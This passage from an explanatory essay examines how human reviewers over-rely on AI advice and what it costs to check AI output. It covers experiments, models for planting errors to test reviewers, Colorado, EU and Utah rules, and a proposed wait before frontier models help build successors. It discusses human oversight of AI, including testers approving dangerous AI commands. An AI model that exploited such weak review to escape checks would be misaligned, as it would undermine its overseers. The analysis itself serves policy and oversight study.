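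The researchers call following poor advice over-reliance. People who over-relied more than most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without time pressure. An exploratory analysis suggests that these people benefit from having to answer before seeing the advice, which raised their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. The other participants were about as accurate either way, and on hard puzzles they were faster when they saw the advice first. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely, so an employer would have to observe how each reviewer handles bad advice.

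The puzzles needed no expertise, and mistakes harmed nobody. But people accepted about four in ten poor recommendations even without a time limit, so time pressure can't be the only reason.

### Trust in AI and the kind of error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked people about their attitudes to AI before giving them AI output to check. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, which the participant either accepted or flagged as wrong. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and put in the errors themselves. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest.

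Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although every screen showed those rules. Time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy. When the researchers controlled for other differences between people, slower participants did catch more errors, but they also flagged more correct figures. More time probably helps people who are comparing two numbers more than it helps people who have misunderstood the rule.

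About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This suggests that trust matters, but the test suited sceptics because four of the last seven figures were wrong. Flagging all seven would have scored 57%, and accepting them all 43%. If only one figure in 100 were wrong, a sceptic's false alarms might easily outnumber the extra errors caught. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the rest.

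Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures than the other participants, accepting more wrong ones but also rejecting fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect either. The bonus was worth an average of only 7.5 pence per participant, on top of a payment of £1.95, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards.

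### Explanations and human corrections

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether reviewers catch more errors when an AI explains its recommendation. In the study, 228 people screened 48 entries to a contest for ideas in global health. They worked without AI, with a bare recommendation to pass or reject the entry, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationale made screeners follow the advice more often, but their decisions were no better than with the bare recommendation.

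An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), finds that the rationale mattered only when the AI, GPT-4, rejected an entry on a criterion that called for personal judgment. In those cases, screeners followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria, which are easier to check. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

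Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version of the study, recommendations without explanations improved decisions, but those with explanations did not, because screeners wrongly rejected more entries. In the 2025 version, both kinds of advice had led to better decisions than screening without AI. A rejection counted as wrong if an independent expert panel would have let the entry through, though the panel could also be mistaken about which ideas would succeed. DHInsights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study with a similar warning about doctors and laypeople who judged pictures of skin lesions.

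These results also make review time harder to interpret. A reviewer who spends a minute reading the AI's rationale takes longer than one who approves at a glance, but may not have checked anything.

Reviewers who change the software's answers can also make them worse. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust it. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average, but the loss for the model's estimates was small enough to be due to chance. The students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and made smaller adjustments when they did. They probably had little information that the model lacked, so the result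 may not apply to a doctor who can open a patient's file.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Somebody may have good reason to accept advice that they could improve on. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right. A right answer earns the reward γ, a wrong one costs the penalty β, and working the problem out takes effort worth λ. The person does at least as well by accepting when

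P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If the effort counts as a loss of 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the person does better by accepting the AI's answer even when the AI is nearly ten percentage points less accurate than they are. Time pressure increases λ, because time spent on one problem can't be spent on others. In this model, time pressure and low rewards therefore have the same effect, and either can make someone over-rely on the AI even if they know exactly how accurate it is.

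Holstein and colleagues then gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images. The screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence. Participants got through about 25 images on average, spending at most 12 seconds on each. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to work the answer out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to work the answer out themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

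The bonuses changed people's behavior much more than their accuracy. The first group accepted the AI's answer without trying the problem for 50% of the images, the second for 13% and the third for 20%. Their overall accuracy was 64%, 63% and 65%. Some people in the second group admitted choosing to "solve" an image when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. The third group did better on the images where human review matters most, those that people usually judge better than the AI. Its accuracy on these was 57%, compared with 50% in the first group, though it completed fewer images. An employer that simply rewards longer reviews or more rejections could, as with the second group, get more visible effort without catching more errors.

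Rewards can also draw attention away from a problem. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could see an explanation of why an AI had rated a borrower as risky, which could have revealed that race or gender affected the rating. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonus depended on whether borrowers repaid, since finding discrimination would have earned them nothing.

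### When checking is worth its cost

Whether an organisation should check proposals at all depends on how often they are wrong, how many errors a reviewer catches, and how much an error costs. Checking pays if

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of checking

Suppose a full review costs $1 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $100. If 10% of proposals are bad, a review prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.8 × $100, or $8, so it is well worth its cost. If 0.1% are bad, it prevents an average loss of $0.08, less than a twelfth of its cost. Reviews break even at an error rate of 1.25%.

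A quick look may be the best choice at rates in between. Suppose it catches 30% of errors and we deduct 0.1 from the gain for doing it. The table gives the average gain per proposal after deductions for review.

| Error rate | Full review | Quick look | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.0 | +2.9 | Full review |
| 1% | −0.2 | +0.2 | Quick look |
| 0.1% | −0.92 | −0.07 | No review |

Fast approval can therefore be sensible if errors are uncommon and tolerable. Skipping the review is also reasonable if the reviewer can't tell good proposals from bad ones, or if an automatic check catches the same errors with less effort. At the 14% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, reading a command is worthwhile only if the average harm from leaving it unread is more than seven times the burden of reading it.

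An organisation can also divide proposals by how sure the AI is. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in the paper's analysis lets the AI decide those cases alone and sends the uncertain ones to people. This leaves reviewers more time for each case they see, but it works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

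In practice, reviewers have to guess the error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's ability and choose their effort accordingly, which can determine whether a better AI improves joint results. In the example, a reviewer who believes 0.1% of proposals are bad would see no point in checking. If the true rate is 5%, each skipped review would have prevented a loss of 4 on average.

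### Why reliable software makes checking harder to pay for

The calculation changes again when one party bears the loss and another does the checking. The more reliable an AI becomes, the more an organisation has to pay people to keep checking it, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

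In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is wrong with probability p × (1 − q(e)). The employer can find out whether an answer is right but can't see how hard the reviewer looked. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer, checking raises the reviewer's chance of getting it by only p × q(e), because the AI is usually right. To make checking worthwhile for the reviewer, the bonus has to exceed the cost of checking divided by p × q(e).

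If checking an answer takes effort worth 1 and catches 80% of errors, the bonus has to be at least 12.5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 125 at 1%, and 1,250 at 0.1%. The employer would pay it for nearly every answer. If an error costs 10,000 and the error rate is 0.1%, checking prevents an average loss of 8 for an effort worth 1, so it is worthwhile. But unchecked errors cost an average of only 10 per answer, so no employer would pay a bonus of 1,250 to prevent them. According to the Wharton summary, an organisation in this position may rationally delay using the AI, rely on it without checks, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

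Yin and colleagues show that bonuses that depend only on accuracy don't solve the problem, however complicated they are. Checking a random sample of the answers doesn't solve it either, since nearly all of them would be right whether or not the reviewer had looked. The researchers propose planting errors instead. If the employer deliberately falsifies 5% of the AI's answers and pays 25 for each one the reviewer corrects, careful checking earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 25, or 1, per answer. That just covers the effort, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The scheme costs the employer about 1 per answer instead of 1,250, and also reveals the reviewer's catch rate. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to look only for the fakes.

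In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort, and the employer can't fine them. A doctor who cares about patients, or who could lose a medical licence, has other reasons to check. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms may not be enough when the AI rarely fails. The experiments don't settle this, because the advice in them was wrong much more often than a reliable product's would be.

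### Rare but very large losses

A low error rate justifies skipping reviews only if no single error is disastrous. Suppose again that 0.1% of proposals are bad. Of every 100 bad ones, 99 cause a loss of 100 each and one causes a loss of a million. The average loss per error is then about 10,100, and a full review prevents an average loss of about 8 per proposal, as much as it did when 10% of proposals were bad and each error caused a loss of 100.

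Reviewers would have trouble learning this from experience. The million-dollar error occurs about once in 100,000 proposals, so someone who reviews 200 a day would see it roughly once every two years. In the meantime, checking would seem a waste of time, and an audit of a few thousand proposals would probably support that impression. The average also assumes that the organisation can survive the loss, but a small firm would not survive even one loss like Knight Capital's.

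The catch rate for the most serious errors may also differ from the average. Beck and colleagues' participants were good at spotting wrong digits but missed most of the errors they needed to understand the rules to spot. If the most serious errors are of that second kind, the 80% catch rate in the example is too high, and hiring reviewers who know the rules may help more than giving the same reviewers more time.

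The answer also depends on whose losses count. If an insurer wrongly refuses a $350 blood test, a review with an 80% chance of noticing the mistake is worth up to $280 to the patient, but nothing to the insurer unless the patient appeals.

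## Rules that require real review or a fixed wait

An organisation has little reason to pay for careful review when somebody else bears the loss, unless the law requires it. If the law requires only a human decision, a person may comply by signing within a second. Colorado and the European Union have tried to define when a person has really made a decision. Utah is letting doctors move from approving an AI's prescriptions to auditing them, and the head of Anthropic has proposed a compulsory wait that human approval cannot shorten.

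### What counts as influence in Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a law on automated decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, even if a person makes the final choice. To meet that test, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law excludes clerical uses and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

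The law gives rights to people harmed by a decision but, unlike the insurance laws at issue in the Cigna case, doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A company whose software materially influenced a rejection must explain the software's role within 30 days. It must also let the rejected person correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", request a human review. A company can avoid these duties by showing that its own staff made the decision without much help from the software.

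It is hard to tell whether a score influenced a recruiter who saw it, and the recruiter may not know either. Colorado therefore presumes influence in some circumstances and lets the company present evidence against it. The Colorado Department of Law's August *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions. The stricter one treated an output as trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The looser one let a company show that other information had played a much larger role. The department chose the looser one for its October draft, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

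The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. The rules, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presume that software influenced a decision if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". Both earlier drafts presumed influence only if the decision also agreed with the output. According to Staney, seeing the output is now enough, and a decision that contradicts it is evidence in the company's favour.

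### Evidence that a person decided

To rebut the presumption, a company can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output. It can also show that this person had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary". Neither of the August versions mentioned time. The rules don't set a minimum time, but a recruiter who reviews 200 ranked candidates in an hour, at 18 seconds each, would have trouble meeting this standard.

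Staney recounts an example from the rules in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The state still presumes that the scores mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

Many employers will fall between these two cases. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of software that picks ten of 87 applicants for interview. Even if the employer interviews all ten carefully, nobody has looked at the other 77. Spending ten minutes on each of the 87 would take 14.5 hours. The employer could instead accept that the law applies, send 77 explanations and review only the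 applicants who ask. If 5% ask, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, that means about four reviews and 40 minutes of work. Many employers will probably choose this, so the law may produce more notices than early human judgment.

The evidence in the rules also shows only that a reviewer could have exercised judgment. Anthropic's testers had the authority to reject a dangerous command, but most approved it. A time log could show that a file was open for ten minutes while the recruiter did something else. In October, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed Contestability's comment *Making review rights usable*, requesting records of what reviewers actually considered. Such records would help a rejected applicant find a mistake, though a reviewer can tick a box for a document after only glancing at it.

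The stricter August version listed a better kind of evidence, a judgment the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the software's output. Swaroop and colleagues' experiment suggests that this step also changes decisions. People under time pressure followed fewer poor recommendations when they had to answer first, though they took longer. An employer could learn still more by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many its recruiters catch.

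### Business objections and weak enforcement

Crenshaw argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation and that the rule "penalizes accuracy", because the presumption would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software. Agreement alone does not show that a reviewer relied on the software. If a recruiter and a program independently judge candidates on a yes-or-no question and each is right 90% of the time, they will agree in 82% of cases. The adopted presumption no longer seems to depend on agreement, but it covers more decisions, so the Chamber is unlikely to welcome the change.

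Crenshaw also thought the presumption would weaken the incentive to conduct human reviews. This is less convincing, since a careful reviewer can produce evidence that a careless one can't. But a company can't know which decisions somebody will challenge, so it has to keep evidence about all of them. The law requires it to keep records for at least three years if they are needed to show compliance.

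Nobody knows what this will cost. The Chamber complained that the department had published no estimate, and asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected to the timetable and to conflicts with existing laws. For comparison, MultiState's *California's Proposed Rules on Automated Decision-Making Technology* cites an official estimate that an early draft of California's rules would have direct costs to business of $835 million in the first year. California's rules differ from Colorado's, and California's chamber of commerce thought the estimate was too low.

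California's final rules take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado judges the reviewer by similar criteria, but it starts by presuming that the software mattered. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, called Colorado's threshold significantly lower and asked the state to tighten it. Consumer and privacy groups, including EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

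Enforcement may be weak at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. That grace period doesn't cover knowing or repeated violations, and it ends in 2030. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April over an earlier version of the law. Staney writes that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and that on 3 December the adopted rules were not yet final. Companies could therefore wait a long time to learn what evidence of a real review the state will accept.

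### Human review after a rejection

When a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the statute requires a trained reviewer who considers the primary evidence, has the authority to override the decision and "does not default to the system output". Under the adopted rules, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist with the review.

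The August draft gives an example of what the department had in mind. Software predicts that a tenant won't pay, and the landlord refuses to renew the lease. The tenant finds that the software counted violations of the rental agreement but not the investigations that cleared the tenant. Running the software again would repeat the mistake, so the reviewer has to look at the tenant's evidence. A similar duty to check evidence outside the file might have saved the school in Minab.

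Another example in the draft requires much less of the reviewer. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. Like the batch approvals at Cigna, this check wouldn't reveal whether the general rule was wrong for this customer.

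The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. A company could meet that standard by reversing a few low-stakes decisions, much as some participants in Holstein and colleagues' study gamed their bonus.

Under the draft, whether a review was commercially reasonable depended on the harm to the person, whether the harm was reversible, the value of looking at the evidence and the cost to the company. This test is close to the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile, but it also counts the applicant's loss, which a company would otherwise ignore. The draft included a presumption that a review was reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of a basic need such as housing.

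Banning AI from the review keeps it independent but may make it somewhat less accurate. A human reviewer working without software will be slower and may miss things the software would find.

### European rules on scores and automation bias

European data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid this by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a related case in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), in which a lender had refused someone a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

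The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant would have trouble getting an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

The ruling's criterion is how much the outcome depends on the score, regardless of who signs the refusal, but that is difficult to measure. A lender may agree with nearly every score because its staff copy them or because the scores are good. An auditor could tell which by giving staff the same application with different scores and checking whether their decisions change. The ruling doesn't require such a test. It can give applicants a right to human intervention and to contest the decision, but it doesn't ensure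 that the person who intervenes reviews the case carefully.

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

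Knowing that a system can be wrong may not help reviewers much. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and for most high-risk uses the maker assesses its own compliance. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers allowed exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. One reviewer can't sign for both, but two reviewers who trust the system may still make the same mistake.

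Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody has therefore been able to observe yet whether it changes how people review.

### From approval to auditing in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks in stages. At every stage, the AI can choose only from a short, preset list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

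| Patients | What the doctor does | Wait for a doctor | What happens to an error the doctor notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes | The patient never gets the prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | No | The doctor can correct it, perhaps after treatment has started |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No | As above, but most errors fall outside the sample |

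The doctor is in the loop only for the first 100 patients. After that, the doctor audits decisions already made and can spend as long as needed on each file without keeping a patient waiting. This removes one reason for rubber-stamping, but the doctor can no longer prevent an error, only correct it and help stop it from happening again.

Auditing a sample instead of reviewing every patient also saves much more time as the number of patients grows. At five minutes per patient, reviewing the first 500 takes about 42 hours. If the service later treats 1,000 patients a week, reviewing everyone would take 83 hours a week, but checking a sample of 20 would take 100 minutes. Small samples are good for finding widespread faults but not rare ones. If 20% of prescriptions are wrong, a careful doctor has a 99% chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 20, but if 1% are wrong, the chance is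 only 18%.

The early stages are meant to show whether the AI is reliable enough for less supervision, but 100 patients are too few to show much. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 contain no errors. The first 500 would almost certainly contain some, but the doctor still has to notice them. A doctor who caught only 14% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would have about an even chance of finding none among the 500. The pilot could then move on to weekly samples without the doctor having found a single error.

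Utah could check this by having a second doctor review some of the same files without seeing the first doctor's answers. The pilot would also be safer if it had to meet a limit on the measured error rate, as well as a number of patients, before moving to the next stage, and if it returned to individual approval after a bad audit.

With these additions, auditing could restore real judgment, though about the software's overall performance rather than each patient. That tradeoff is reasonable for acne creams, since most mistakes are mild and reversible, but would be poor for air strikes or searches, which can't be undone.

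### A wait that a signature cannot shorten

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer whose new model is much stronger than its earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. His proposed legislation also includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

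A fixed wait sets a minimum for the total delay. Even if an executive approves the new model after 20 seconds, the model can't help with its successor until the wait ends. A company therefore gains no time by rushing the review, because a careful 60-day review wouldn't add to the delay.

During the wait, people and older models could continue building the next model. Suppose they would need 100 days to finish it without the new model. After a 90-day wait, they have done 90% of the work, and the new model helps with the rest. The table shows the total time to finish the next model, depending on the new model's ability.

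| Time the new model would need for the whole job | No wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 days | 80 days | 92 days | 98 days |
| 20 days | 20 days | 68 days | 92 days |
| 2 days | 2 days | 61 days | 90 days |

A 90-day wait delays research by 18 days if the new model is only slightly faster than the old arrangement, but by 88 days if it is 50 times faster. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI contributes modestly to AI research, but would slow research substantially if it began to accelerate very quickly. In terms of Amdahl's law, the wait adds a step that no improvement in AI can speed up.

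A company could leave the model untouched during a 90-day wait and learn nothing about it, which is why the testing in Amodei's plan matters. Ninety days is at least a realistic length for a serious examination. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

Checking whether 90 days have passed is much easier than checking whether a reviewer thought carefully. But an inspector would also have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" and whether it had helped to build the next one. A company might split one large advance into smaller ones, none of which would trigger the wait. Engineers might also use the new model for ordinary programming that ends up in its successor. Evaluators inside the company could look for this in its usage records if the company gave them full access.

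Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to serve themselves. Anthropic has an interest in the rules, and a large company can withstand a delay more easily than a small one. But Anthropic would have to wait too, while a small company without a much stronger model would not.

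Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. If a rival in a country without the rule is less than 90 days behind, it could catch up during the wait, so the rule would work best under an international agreement. A wait also delays whatever good the next model would do. If the rule stopped a new model from helping with safety research, it could slow work on making its successor safer. People who most fear such models could object that the wait is too short and that it ends whether or not the tests have gone well. Meeting those objections would require the government to use its power to block training.

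Letting officials grant exceptions would also weaken the rule. American merger law usually makes companies wait 30 days after they notify the government of a large deal, but officials can end the wait early. If they could do the same for AI models, companies would again have a reason to press for quick approval.
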